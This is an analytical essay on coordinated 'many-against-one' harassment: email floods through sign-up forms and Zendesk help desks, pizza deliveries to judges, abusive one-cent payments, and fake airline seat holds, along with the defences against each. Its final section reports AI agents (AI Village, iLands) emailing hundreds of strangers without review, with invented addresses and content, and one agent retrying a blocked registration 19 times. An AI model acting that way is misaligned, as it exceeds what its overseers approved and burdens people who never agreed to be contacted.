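Spam Resource (2016) summed up Spamhaus's position by calling open sign-up forms "attractive nuisances", a legal term for hazards, such as unfenced swimming pools, whose owners are responsible because they predictably attract children. The term suits a list that accepts any address without checking, but it is less fair to one that already used confirmed opt-in and still sent its share of the 81,000 messages. Linford said the listings targeted the open lists. But customers of a mail company often share its network addresses, so a shop with a well-protected form could have its email blocked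 because of another customer's open form.

A more serious problem is that attackers move to weaker sites. M3AAWG (2017) reported that they did this after the best-known lists responded to the first attacks by adding defences against bots. It doubted that relying on the owners of the weaker sites would work, because so many of those sites are poorly protected or out of date. A blocklist threatens a company that makes its living from delivering bulk mail, but it probably matters much less to the owner of a neglected WordPress site who never checks whether its account notices arrive. WordPress sites accounted for half of the 2016 attack.

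Nobody seems to have counted the unprotected forms before and after the listings, as researchers had done with the time servers, so it is hard to say how much the pressure achieved. Spamhaus described the clean-up as quick and efficient in most cases, but it was judging its own campaign. Most of the listings blocked nothing, so it is also hard to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the information that came with it, though a warning carries more weight when it comes from an organisation that can block most of a company's mail. The floods continued, and Payer and Wüest examined 24 of them from two months in late 2024, all against customers of one email security firm. They averaged 1,957 emails each, and the largest brought in 3,387 an hour, to people who normally received fewer than ten.

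M3AAWG's own proposal was to help the recipient's mail provider, the only party that can see the whole flood. *A Message Header to Identify Subscription Form Mail* (Levine, 2017) describes a line that a site adds to the technical header of any email triggered by a web form. If hundreds of these messages suddenly arrive for one person, the provider can recognise the flood and protect the mailbox. By October 2017, several companies had begun using the header, and some mail providers were taking it into account. Levine's draft expired in May 2020 without becoming a standard, though M3AAWG still suggests the header in its 2026 guidance. This approach also depends on the sites that send the mail, and the owner of a neglected site is unlikely to add the header.

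## The Zendesk floods and why each service's own rate limit was not enough

The next large email floods came from help desks that all ran on Zendesk, a platform that companies rent to handle customer support. Zendesk could therefore count messages across all of these help desks, whereas the neglected websites behind many other floods have no common supplier that could do this. When someone fills in a support form, Zendesk opens a record of the request, called a ticket, and usually emails an acknowledgement in the company's name.

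In October 2025 Krebs, one of the targets of the 2016 floods, began receiving acknowledgements of requests he had never made. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that thousands arrived within a few hours, from hundreds of Zendesk's corporate customers. Whoever submitted a request could write its subject line, and the notice repeated it. Some subject lines warned of a supposed police investigation, and others insulted him. The emails came from the companies' own domains, so a reply to a notice from The Washington Post would have gone to the newspaper's help desk.

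In *Support Ticket #1*, another recipient that month listed notices from 17 companies over three days, about one from each. The first looked genuine and passed the usual technical checks of an email's origin. Support staff at some of the companies then wrote to ask what the problem was, so the flood wasted their time too.

### The setting that allowed it

This was possible because each company let people submit requests under any email address without logging in, and had Zendesk reply automatically to every new ticket. Zendesk told Krebs that it advised customers to accept tickets only from verified users, but that some preferred anonymous requests for business reasons. Those reasons can be good, since someone locked out of an account cannot log in to ask for help. In its public advisory, Zendesk called the floods "relay spam" and described them as a possible side effect of the setting rather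 than a vulnerability.

Zendesk's support team first advised the recipient in *Support Ticket #1* to mark the notices as spam and block them. The recipient objected that spam reports would damage the reputation of legitimate support addresses, and that blocking would stop replies to any real request later. By 17 October Zendesk was telling people to ignore or delete the emails instead. The flood stopped soon afterwards, though the recipient could not tell whether Zendesk had fixed something or the companies had changed their settings.

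### The waves of 2026

The floods resumed in January 2026. Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026) reports that some people complained of more than 1,000 emails. Zendesk said it had added monitoring and limits to detect unusual activity and stop it sooner. But by 5 February another wave had begun, according to CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team. This time many of the emails asked people to activate an account. TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* (2026) describes the new wave as a sign that the added protections were not working.

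Nobody has established a motive. Malwarebytes knew of no malicious links or phishing in the emails and suggested that somebody might be testing the system, bear a grudge against Zendesk or enjoy the disruption. Other email floods from the same period had a clearer purpose. The Swiss government's cyber security centre (NCSC) warned in *Week 6* (2026) that criminals were using floods to hide a single important message, such as notice of a purchase from a hijacked account. Fortra's *Mail Bombing as a Pretext* (2026) describes attackers who flood an employee's inbox and then call, posing as the IT department.

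No public source attributes the Zendesk floods to AI agents. A Zendesk employee wrote about "automated scripts", and a script would probably have been enough to cause the floods, because the help desks used forms from the same supplier.

### How a rate limit works

Zendesk already had rate limits in October 2025, and Krebs received thousands of messages anyway. A common way to build such a limit is the *token bucket*, which has a capacity, *b*, and a refill rate, *q*. The bucket starts with *b* tokens, and each request uses one. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses or delays the request. New tokens arrive at *q* per hour until the bucket is full. Over any period of *t* hours, the service therefore accepts at most *b* + *qt* requests.

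A token bucket's capacity allows a short burst of requests, while its refill rate limits the long-run average. Suppose a help desk gives each customer a bucket of three tokens that refills at one an hour. A customer who spots two mistakes in an order can report both at once, but a script that runs all day gets only 27 requests through (the initial 3 plus 24 refilled over the day).

Zendesk accepts 20 emailed support requests an hour from one user, suspends the next 20 and rejects the rest. It designed this limit to stop mail loops, in which two automatic systems keep replying to each other. The limit fails if the other system sends each message from a new address, because Zendesk then counts each one as coming from a different user.

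### What the limit counts

A service keeps a separate bucket for each thing it counts, and this choice matters at least as much as the two parameters.

A rate limit can count requests by network address, which works for anonymous forms because it requires no login. But SAP (2022), in advice to businesses with sign-up forms, warns that bots often change their addresses. A strict limit can also block legitimate users, since everyone in an office may share one address.

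Counting requests by account partly avoids both problems, but anonymous requests have no account to count by, so the service would have to ask for a credential that carries a quota.

A platform can also count by **sending organisation**, giving each company that rents the software its own limit. In July 2026 Zendesk extended such a limit on ticket updates to its older customers. It was meant to keep the service stable for all customers, and it does not protect a person who gets one message from each company.

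The remaining choice is to count by recipient. SAP recommends limiting how often a form accepts the same mailbox, no matter who enters it. Customer.io, a marketing platform, lets a company cap the messages it sends to each person, as *Message frequency limits* explains, but the company can exempt order confirmations and similar notices. With either limit, a company still doesn't know how much mail the person is getting from everyone else.

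### N times r

If *N* services each allow *r* messages to one person in a given period, that person can receive *N* × *r* messages without any service exceeding its limit. If 500 help desks each used the bucket described above to limit notices to one address, each could send four in the first hour (3 + 1), for a total of 2,000.

The flood of notices Krebs received fits this pattern. He gave no exact totals, but if 300 companies each sent him ten notices over three hours, he would have received 3,000, while each company would have averaged fewer than four an hour. Even a limit of 20 an hour on each help desk would not have stopped them. Zendesk did not say what its own limits counted, but it acknowledged to Krebs that somebody had used its systems in a "distributed, many-against-one manner".

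Lowering *r* does not solve the problem. To keep 300 help desks to a total of 20 messages an hour, each could write to any one person only once every 15 hours. A customer with two problems on the same day would get no acknowledgement of the second. Any service that contacts people must be able to send at least one message, so the total can always reach *N*. The flood in *Support Ticket #1* was already close to that minimum, with about one notice from each company. Optimizely's *List bombing* reports that in the 2016 floods, one mail company's 3,000 clients received about 22,000 false sign-ups, or only about seven each.

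Rossow's calculation for time servers had the same form, but those servers belonged to many unconnected owners, while all the Zendesk notices passed through one company's systems.

### Counting each recipient across a whole platform

Only the platform can replace its customers' separate limits with a single limit on messages to each recipient, counted across all customers. The maximum a recipient can receive from that platform then stays the same, however many help desks the attacker uses.

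Mailchimp, which sends newsletters for other companies, has had a limit like this for years. An error message that andynguyen2015 (2019) posted on a support forum shows Mailchimp refusing an address because it "has signed up to a lot of lists very recently".

The limit may also turn away real subscribers. In *User Sync "signed up to a lot of lists recently" error* (2017), the operator of a fitness training site complained that Mailchimp had rejected about 25 per cent of its users for recently joining too many lists. The operator did not believe that so many had done so, but some of the accounts may have been fake. When JDHillb reported more than 25 similar refusals in two days, the first person to reply suggested that the addresses came from spam sign-ups. Neither complaint gives enough detail to show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

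The limit is certain to affect the target of a flood, because the attacker has used up the target's allowance. This hardly matters for a newsletter, but it matters more for a help desk, since someone whose inbox was flooded to hide a theft may urgently need to contact a shop. A help desk platform can reduce this problem by limiting only the automatic replies, so that staff still receive every request.

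The platform needs no new data, because it already handles all the addresses. But it uses what it learned from one customer to make decisions for another. A list's owner can also learn from Mailchimp's error message something about what has happened to a person's address elsewhere. A vaguer message would avoid this.

Each platform's limit covers only the mail sent through it, so a person can still receive as much as all the platforms' limits allow combined. The limit helps more when a few platforms send most of the mail. Touil (2026), in *Subscription Bombing Feeds Fake IT Helpdesk Calls on Teams*, reports that Fortra saw four large sending platforms most often in the floods it tracked, which suggests that limits at a few companies could help a good deal. Payer and Wüest studied the software behind the websites in their 24 floods and found no such concentration. The most common program, WordPress,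 ran only 16 per cent of the sending domains. Both findings can be true, because sites built with different software may hire the same company to deliver their mail. When sites send their own mail, no company can count how many messages they send to one person in total.

### Verification before any automatic reply

Zendesk chose a different main remedy. Zendesk (2026) announced in February that anonymous requests through web forms would no longer immediately open an active ticket. It would instead suspend the ticket and email a link to the address on the form. The automatic reply would go out only after somebody clicked the link or a staff member released the ticket. The change reached customers in stages between March and May. It did not apply to signed-in users or to requests sent by email.

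This needs no data beyond the address on the form, but genuine users have to click an emailed link for every request, even if they verified the same address the day before. Customers protested in *Verification for anonymous help center requests* (2026), a thread on Zendesk's forum. One was an email provider whose users often write because they cannot get into their email, so they could not open the link. Other customers feared that requests with legal deadlines, such as demands to delete personal data, would go unnoticed among the suspended tickets. Several said they had spent years teaching people not to click on links in unexpected emails.

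On 6 March a Zendesk product manager wrote that the company did not plan to let customers turn verification off permanently. Less than two weeks later Zendesk added a setting that let them do so, but warned that it might turn verification back on during an attack. The protection therefore again depends partly on companies that bear little of the harm. The default still helps, because verification is now on for companies that never check their settings.

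Zendesk's staff did not quite agree on how necessary verification was. The announcement described it as more reliable than rate limits and detection. But in *Verification for anonymous help center requests*, the product manager called it "not our preferred method for stopping spam" and hoped that other measures, mostly rate limits and detection, could stop attacks without it. Those measures would spare genuine users the extra step, but similar ones had failed in October and, according to TechRadar, again in February. Zendesk does not appear to have published figures on how well verification has worked since.

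Verification, like confirmed opt-in for newsletters, still sends a first message, so 500 false requests can still put 500 emails in someone's inbox. It does prevent later messages, including puzzled questions from support staff, and it stops the attacker from choosing the subject line. To reduce the volume as well, Zendesk would have to limit how many verification emails one address can receive across all its customers. The recipient in *Support Ticket #1*, who had proposed verification to Zendesk in October, similarly suggested protecting the verification emails with rate limits, bot detection and CAPTCHA.

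### Notices without a stranger's words

A simpler change is to omit everything the submitter wrote from the automatic reply. Each company can do this by editing a template, and Zendesk recommended it in its advisory. It requires no data sharing and has little effect on genuine users, though an acknowledgement that does not repeat the question is less useful to someone with several open requests.

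One financial company argued in the forum thread that its notices already contained no such text, so it posed no risk and should not have to verify anyone. An attacker indeed could not have sent insults or false police warnings through its help desk. But three of the 17 companies in *Support Ticket #1* also left the subject line out of their notices, and their emails still arrived with the others. Removing the text stops an attacker from using the notice to threaten someone, and perhaps makes the attack less satisfying, but it does not reduce the number of messages.

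### Filtering by the recipient's mail provider

The recipient's mail provider can count messages from every platform and every independent site. Ordinary spam filtering is of limited use because many flood emails pass through it. In one organisation that Payer and Wüest studied closely, more than 70 per cent had a spam score low enough to reach the inbox. They recommend that providers limit how many messages an inbox accepts from new senders. Even the smallest of the 24 floods in their study brought 81 emails in an hour, far above the normal rate, so a provider should be able to recognise a flood quickly.

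Deciding what to do with the mail is difficult. Rejecting all unfamiliar senders would lose genuine first messages, just as Jakobsson and Menczer's filter would. If the provider moves the messages to a separate folder, the user still has to search through thousands of them. Payer and Wüest suggest marking known good senders and grouping similar notices, which at least makes the important messages easier to find.

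A provider can do all this with the mail it already receives. It could be more selective if websites identified the messages that their forms had triggered, as Levine proposed in the draft that expired in 2020. His header would also have included part of the network address of whoever filled in the form, which might help a provider connect requests made through different sites. This would pass information about a website's visitors to other companies. Levine wrote that he and German internet providers, who had strong views on what they could lawfully include, had settled how much of the address to hide.

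The draft also defined a code that the provider could return to the sending system when rejecting a message as part of a flood. A help desk that had sent only one acknowledgement would then have learned, without harm to its reputation, that hundreds of others were writing to the same person.

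## Bookings, deliveries and payment messages used against people and businesses

Some services do more than send an email when a stranger makes a request. A restaurant cooks a meal and delivers it to a house, and an airline takes a seat off sale while the customer decides whether to pay. Each costs somebody money, so the business has a reason to check requests and can ask for payment first. A single request can also do harm, because an unexpected delivery to someone's front door can be a threat in a way that one unwanted newsletter is not.

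### Pizza deliveries to judges

In 2024 and 2025, US federal judges began receiving unordered pizzas at home. CBS News' *Federal judges targeted nationwide by "pizza doxxings"* reports that about two dozen of the orders gave the recipient's name as Daniel Anderl. Anderl was the son of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey. In 2020, a lawyer posing as a delivery person shot him dead at the family's home.

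Using Daniel Anderl's name on the orders turned a nuisance into a threat. Rogin and Anderson report in *Federal judges describe violent threats amid dehumanizing attacks from political leaders* that John McConnell, a judge in Rhode Island, found his delivery deeply disturbing once he noticed the name. Robert Lasnik, a judge in Washington state, told Fortune (2025) that pizzas in Anderl's name had gone to his home and to those of his two adult children, who live in different cities. He took this to mean that the sender knew where they all lived and that they "could end up dead like Daniel Anderl did".

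Lasnik's deliveries followed news coverage in which he had criticised attacks on judges. The Spokesman-Review reports that J. Michelle Childs, an appeals judge in Washington, D.C., received seven anonymous deliveries in a few months, including one shortly after she took part in a ruling against the Trump administration. The timing supports the view that the senders wanted to intimidate judges over their work. Security analysts have also warned that someone could use a hoax delivery to confirm an official's address or lure the official to the door.

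Estimates of the scale vary. Salas said the Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, had told her of more than 100 deliveries to judges and their families since 2024. *Staying safe*, a Judicature article giving judges security advice, refers to hundreds of judges. A letter from Senator Richard Durbin, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), reports at least 20 orders in Anderl's name, close to the CBS News figure.

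A restaurant that received one ordinary order could hardly have noticed the pattern, which emerged only when judges reported their deliveries and somebody compared them. A limit on deliveries per recipient would not have helped either, since even the seven sent to Childs were spread over months.

The response has mainly been a criminal investigation. In March 2026 the director of the Marshals Service told The Washington Times (2026) that the investigation was still open, the FBI and the CIA were helping, and he was very satisfied with its progress. Judicature treats the deliveries as a sign that existing protection is inadequate and recommends better removal of judges' addresses from the internet. Removal may keep new senders from finding a judge, but it cannot help against someone who already has the address.

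WPLG's *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026) describes two studies in which judges had changed their commutes, hired guards and installed panic buttons. One judge considered a different ruling to protect their family, according to So's *Studies reveal that US judge pondered changing ruling in response to threats* (2026). The studies covered threats and harassment in general, so they do not show how much of this was due to pizza deliveries.

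### Abusive messages on one-cent payments

A bank transfer usually has room for a short description, such as "rent for May". In 2020 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest retail bank, noticed disturbing messages in the account of a customer experiencing domestic violence and searched for similar messages in other accounts. The bank's *CBA moves on technology facilitated abuse* (2020) reports that more than 8,000 customers had received several small deposits with potentially abusive descriptions within three months. The messages ranged from jokes with swear words to serious threats, so not all of these customers were in danger.

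Bank transfers appealed to abusers because they still got through when other channels were closed. One woman had blocked her former partner's phone number and social media accounts and moved house, but he kept reaching her through hundreds of tiny payments. Commonwealth Bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) puts his total cost at about $2.38, which would buy 238 messages at one cent each. The messages also stay on the recipient's bank statements. The Parliament of Australia's *Financial providers*, a chapter from an inquiry into financial abuse, notes that she may have to show those statements to a landlord or lender.

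Commonwealth Bank changed its terms of use and began blocking payments with offensive words. It stopped 106,000 transactions between May and July 2021, according to iTnews' *CBA turns to machine learning to combat abusive messaging*. But senders could easily disguise a word, and the filter missed threats that contain no offensive language, such as "I'm watching you".

The bank therefore built a machine learning model that also considers the relationship between the two customers and the pattern of messages over time. *How AI is helping Australia's biggest bank stop domestic violence perpetrators* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the bank monitors each case the model identifies for one to three months and scores how likely it is to be abuse. In high-risk cases, specialist staff then contact the recipient and can set up a safe account or unlink the phone number or email address the sender has been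 using for payments. The staff can also send the abuser a warning letter, and in extreme cases the bank closes the abuser's account.

The letters produced the clearest result. An early version of the model found 229 potentially serious cases, and the bank wrote to about 40 of the worst senders. Its deputy chief executive told a parliamentary committee that all of them stopped sending abusive messages. The group was small, there was no comparison group, and the bank could not see whether the senders harassed people by other means. Still, the letters could work because a bank, unlike a restaurant that receives an anonymous order, knows who its customers are and can take away something they need.

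Identification also helps the police. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, helped produce a guide to recognising abusive payment messages. AUSTRAC's *Preventing misuse and criminal communication through payment text fields* states that businesses then sent the agency more reports of abuse and that the project led to the arrest of several high-risk offenders.

It is less clear whether the abuse has declined. By February 2026 Commonwealth Bank had blocked more than one million messages since 2020. At the mid-2021 rate, the total would have passed two million, so the bank is probably blocking messages less often. Yet its customer advocate said the abuse was not becoming less frequent. Both could be true, because the filter counts only the messages it recognises. The figures for serious abuse don't settle the question either, because they use different units. Finextra's *CBA to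 release AI source code for countering abusive transaction messages* reported that the model was finding about 1,500 high-risk *cases* a year when the bank offered it to other banks in 2023. The 2026 figure is about 3,600 high-risk *transactions* a year, and one case can include many transactions.

*Customer-owned banks move to stop products being used for abuse* (Martin, 2026) reports that 23 customer-owned Australian banks have also rewritten their terms to set out consequences for misuse.

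### Seats held and never bought

False reservations differ from the other two cases because the business is the target. Airline websites typically hold a chosen seat for 30 minutes to several hours before the customer has to pay. Someone who keeps renewing these holds can make a flight look full without buying a ticket. Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues call this "denial of inventory" in *When Features Gets Exploited*. Most of them work for Amadeus, which runs booking systems for airlines.

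In May 2022 somebody held seats on a single flight with false bookings, making each new reservation as soon as the previous hold expired. Amadeus could see the attack because reservations for six people suddenly became common. Although the airline ran hundreds of flights a week, the false bookings for this one flight changed the whole airline's figures for that week.

Amadeus responded by limiting each reservation to four passengers. The false bookings shifted to groups of four, and the flight continued to receive many of them. The limit did little because holding 60 seats takes 15 reservations for four people instead of ten for six, and a program can easily make five more. A real family of six, however, has to split its booking.

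Amadeus also blocked requests by technical features of the browser and device. The attackers changed these features an average of 5.3 hours after each new rule. They did not stop until two days before departure, and Chiapponi and colleagues do not say that any of the defences made them stop. Their motive is unknown. People hold stock like this to hurt a competitor, to resell it or to force down a price that depends on demand, and some may only want to cause disruption.

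People sometimes make these bookings by hand, without bots. In December 2024 Amadeus found an unusual number of held seats at another airline, with the same passenger names in changing orders and an occasional misspelling. This pattern suggested that a person was typing the names, probably to secure particular seats. The usual checks for automated traffic do not detect manual bookings, but the repeated names made these noticeable.

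Chiapponi and colleagues thought the attackers of May 2022 probably used artificial intelligence, because they adapted so quickly. That is weak evidence, since a programmer can also change a script every few hours, and AI agents built on language models were not yet in common use. The bank's customers sent the abusive payments themselves, as far as anyone has reported, and investigators had not publicly identified who ordered the pizzas. None of this evidence links an AI agent to a booking, call or order intended to harass someone. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list did interfere with a booking, but its operator had not asked it to. Businesses expect more agents among their customers. In *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), Commonwealth Bank foresees people using outside agents for their banking and reserves the right to restrict any agents that pose a material risk.

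### What a deposit can stop

If an airline lets customers hold seats for free, an attacker can do so repeatedly at almost no cost. A small deposit can deter attacks that depend on repetition while costing most honest customers little. Suppose the airline charged one dollar for each two-hour hold and deducted it from the fare. A customer who bought the ticket would pay nothing extra, but keeping 100 seats off sale for ten days would take 12,000 holds and cost $12,000.

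Requiring payment in advance does much less to prevent a single act, because someone who sends a pizza to threaten a judge may be quite willing to pay for it. Prepayment would protect the restaurant from the cost of an unwanted meal and might leave a record for the police, but a stranger would still come to the judge's door.

People who send abuse through bank transfers already pay for each message, but too little to deter them. The Customer Owned Banking Association told the Australian inquiry that new fee-free payments had made this abuse easier. A 20-cent fee would have raised the cost of 238 one-cent messages from $2.38 to about $50. This might discourage some people, though perhaps not a man who has pursued his former partner through every other channel, and everybody else would have to pay the fee too.

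Requiring payment also deters only people who spend their own money. Chiapponi and colleagues describe a December 2022 attack on an airline that texted passengers their boarding passes. The attackers bought a few tickets with stolen credit cards, then had the passes sent repeatedly to phone numbers in 42 countries. In this type of fraud, called SMS pumping, the attacker usually receives a share of what phone companies earn from the messages. The number of boarding passes sent rose by around 25 per cent.

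The airline did not limit the number of texts per booking, so it noticed the attack only when the total reached a limit for the whole service. It then temporarily withdrew the text option, which ended the attack but also took the feature away from genuine passengers. Chiapponi and colleagues recommend limiting how often each user can request such a feature, even after payment.

### What the safeguards cost honest customers

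A card deposit shuts out people who have no card, and even a refundable one burdens people with little money to spare. Chiapponi and colleagues suggest restricting risky features, such as long holds, to trusted users like verified loyalty programme members. This would disadvantage every new customer. They also propose sending suspected attackers to a decoy website, where they can hold imaginary seats without affecting the real ones. An honest traveller sent there by mistake would believe he had a seat when he did not.

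Deposits can endanger people escaping an abuser. The Australian inquiry heard that abusers use joint accounts to monitor a partner's movements and spending. A hotel deposit paid from a joint account could show the abuser where the partner plans to go, while a free reservation would not appear on the statement.

Identity checks can confirm who someone is without showing that the person agreed to anything. A financial counsellor told the inquiry about an older woman whose daughter held a phone up to her mother's face to unlock a banking app and take out loans. Jasmine Opdam of the Redfern Legal Centre wanted slightly more friction in credit applications, such as a conversation with both borrowers, to give staff a chance to notice abuse.

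Message screening requires a bank to examine what its customers write to one another, and it can delay money that somebody needs. iTnews' *NAB building new capabilities to stop abusive messaging* reports that Ross McEwan, then the head of National Australia Bank (NAB), warned in 2021 that blocking an abusive payment may harm a recipient who is owed the money. NAB said it could remove the message and let the money through. Westpac, another large bank, blocked both until the sender rewrote the message. It argued that many of these payments were tiny and had no purpose except abuse. That is a good reason to block a one-cent transfer, but a parent waiting for child support would be better off with NAB's method.

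Safeguards can also give abusers a new form of control. Australian banks introduced a rule that both partners must approve withdrawals from a joint account, so that neither could empty it alone. Anna Bligh, the head of the Australian Banking Association, told the inquiry that abusers had then used the rule to stop their partners from using the account independently.

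## Unsolicited mail from agents: AI Village and iLands

I found no sign that anyone wanted to harass the recipients in the best-documented cases of AI agents sending strangers unsolicited email. The agents wrote from their own email accounts rather than through a shop's form or a help desk. Some belonged to a research project that had told them to do good, and others to a platform where agents must earn money to pay for their own computing.

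### Charity appeals and thank-you notes

Sage, a non-profit organisation, runs a public experiment called AI Village. It began in April 2025 with four agents, which had a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money as they could for charity. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that the total had reached $1,984 by late September. Over those months the organisers added agents and changed the goal several times. Each agent has a Google account with an email address. The public could at first advise the agents in the chat, but the organisers closed it to the public because, they explain on the AI Village blog, they wanted to be confident the agents' strategies were their own.

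On 20 October the organisers set the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". The timeline on AI Digest, the website that hosts the project, describes how the agents built a screening tool for poverty benefits, failed to promote it on Reddit and then emailed more than 50 charities. None replied. The next goal was to create a popular puzzle game, and the agents sent more than 120 emails to publicise it. (An AI model wrote these summaries, which carry a warning about possible mistakes.)

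The organisers gave a higher count. In a November blog post quoted in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025), they said that four of the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up information. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so probably fewer than half of the emails reached anybody.

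The goal for Christmas Day was "Do random acts of kindness". An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded by thanking famous programmers. Willison reconstructed what happened from the project's public log. Within half an hour the agent had written to Anders Hejlsberg, to Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, and to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go language. It checked that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59 and began looking for a fourth recipient. Meanwhile, another agent, running on GPT-5.2, thanked a charity that teaches computing skills. *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment* includes a statement from the project's site that the agents sent hundreds of these notes before people complained.

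Pike wrote on Bluesky that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected more to the AI industry's spending and its effect on the environment than to the time the email had taken. The email's praise for his work towards simpler software seems to have made him angrier.

### The organisers' defence

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that the agents could email strangers without anyone reviewing the messages first. In his view, only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He thought the November post missed this point by concentrating on the agents' mistakes, which were to be expected. He also criticised the project for signing the emails "Claude Opus 4.5", because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. The email to Pike did name AI Village and give its web address, so he could find out who was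 responsible.

Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the organisers had not yet "grappled with" the question. That is a weak excuse, since the organisers had published their own account of the 300 emails a month earlier. He accepted that they should have acted when the agents began writing to charities. But he thought the emails had wasted very little time, and he argued that agents need email for researchers to see how well they handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event.

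The last argument has some force. AI Digest's *Village blog* describes an event at which four agents brought 23 people together in a park, which would have been hard to arrange without writing to anyone. The agents also asked Schiavo to help with an event and, when Schiavo did not answer at once, listed Schiavo as their "PRIMARY HOPE". A single request like this is a small imposition. But the organisers could have kept this part of the experiment and still had a person approve each email. At a minute each, reviewing 300 emails would have taken five hours over two weeks, and the organisers could still have studied every draft the agents wrote.

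Instead, they changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited emails. Binksmith reported that the agents were complying so far. Willison at first thought disabling the email accounts would be better. He then realised that an agent with free use of a web browser could open an account elsewhere, so the organisers would have to instruct the agents anyway.

### Agents that pay their own way

The mail from iLands came from far more agents than AI Village's and had a commercial purpose. iLands users create AI agents with names, personalities and lasting memories. The agents spend "tokens", iLands' unit for the cost of running them. Ernie Smith, a freelance journalist, shared a post by the founder, Kaixin Tang, that explains the system (Smith (2026)). A thousand tokens represent about one dollar of computing. New agents start with between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, use about 230 a day on average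 and can earn more by selling their work. An agent whose balance reaches zero enters a recoverable state called "Deep Rest".

At the average rate, an agent that earned nothing would run out in two to six weeks, while one $25 job would keep it going for more than three months. Tang wrote that the company was covering much of the cost and did not want to "stress agents out". Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were then in Deep Rest. The system still rewarded agents for finding customers, and the platform itself had few customers, since anyone there who wanted a task done could create an agent to do it. In *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands*, users complain that some agents cannot support themselves.

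By early September 2026 the agents were looking for customers by email. One wrote to Smith to correct a story on his website's error page and offered to do research for him. He reports in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he received more than a dozen such offers in three days, typically for about $25. He was particularly annoyed because he sells research and writing himself.

An iLands agent, favour_ilands (2026), later questioned Smith's figures in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, pointing out that his article also mentions half a dozen emails in two days. The two counts are compatible, because Smith had posted the lower one on 10 September and the number had doubled by the next day, when the article appeared.

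Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in the week after 9 September. Some came within half an hour of each other, and nearly all began by mentioning his research. A few only asked questions, but most requested a donation or offered to work for pay. Koebler's publication received three more emails while he was writing about the problem. The offers it received included a $20 fact-check and, for a fee, an explanation of what an AI agent is.

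The agents may also have burdened people who run small websites. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* that agents tried to open accounts on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. When administrators blocked them, the agents wrote to ask for admission, and one tried to register 19 times. A volunteer who runs one server went back to handing out invitation codes because of false registrations (proprietor, 2026). The volunteer blamed agents from iLands "or whatever the latest thing" was, so their origin is uncertain.

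### What iLands delivered

Tang publicly apologised to Sebo. He said that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but that the burden on recipients was just as real. He wrote that iLands had added a way to unsubscribe and was "continuing to review" three other measures: removing duplicate approaches by different agents, limiting how often agents could write, and letting people stop further contact.

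No outsider appears to have checked the review. Even if its finding is correct, people may still bear much of the responsibility, because iLands had given its agents running costs, a way to earn money and the means to email strangers. Users also influence what their agents do. Codega (2026), in *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module*, followed the public log of an agent called Valdris, which had asked the games site Rascal News to advertise an adventure it was selling for 2,500 tokens. Codega thought the user who created Valdris had probably told it to make and market a product, which would have given the agent a reason to start a mail campaign even if the user hadn't organised one.

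Of the four measures, only the unsubscribe option is known to exist. Smith had found an unsubscribe link in an email by 14 September, and Koebler confirmed the next day that people could use it to refuse all mail from iLands. There seems to be no public evidence that the company has since introduced the other three measures. When favour_ilands described the company's response on 12 October, the link was the only fix mentioned.

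The link probably also helped iLands with a legal problem. Smith had accused the company of ignoring CAN-SPAM, the American law on commercial email. The law lets companies write to strangers, but they must honour a request to stop within ten business days, according to Infobip's *Email lists and consent management*. His accusation looks plausible for sales messages sent without any way to opt out, though no court or regulator seems to have ruled on it. Even under that rule, Sebo could have received another 80 emails if iLands had taken the full ten business days to act on a request from him.

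### How separate agents choose the same person

The agents could have found Sebo without being directed to him. An agent looking for someone who might answer a letter from an AI could sensibly search for people who take AI minds seriously, and would soon find him. Thousands of other agents with the same goal and similar training could reason the same way. DB Pro, a database software company, describes a small example. Its founder had mentioned the product in an online discussion with more than a thousand comments. Two agents found his comment, read the company's website and separately emailed him, one offering research on competitors and the other help with marketing.

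One person can receive a lot of email even if each agent sends very little. If *M* agents each send *k* emails a week, and each email has a probability *p* of going to a particular person, that person will receive an average of *M* × *k* × *p* emails a week. Antipov reports that the iLands site showed more than 70,000 active agents by 16 September. If 70,000 agents each sent one email a week and one in 1,750 of them chose Sebo, he would receive 40 emails a week. With the 27,000 agents in Tang's earlier post, he would receive the same number if one in 675 chose him.

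This is the same *N* times *r* problem that help desks face, except that no attacker picks the target. The agents reason similarly, so their mail is concentrated on people who are easy to find and seem likely to reply. A limit on each agent would again do little.

AI Village provides clearer evidence of how agents choose recipients than of many agents writing to the same person. Given a vague instruction to be kind, one agent chose some of the best-known people in programming, and others could easily have done the same. But Pike reported only one email, and the agents shared a group chat where they could have compared their lists. The agent that wrote to him measured its progress by its own sent folder, which could not show what anyone else had sent him.

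Smith's emails all came from the iLands company's domain, so the company could have counted messages to each recipient across all its agents, as a help desk platform can across its customers. To prevent duplicates, it could check each outgoing email against a shared record and hold it if another agent had recently written to the same address. This would be somewhat arbitrary, because the first agent's email would block later ones even if they offered something more useful, but that seems a small loss for unsolicited sales messages.

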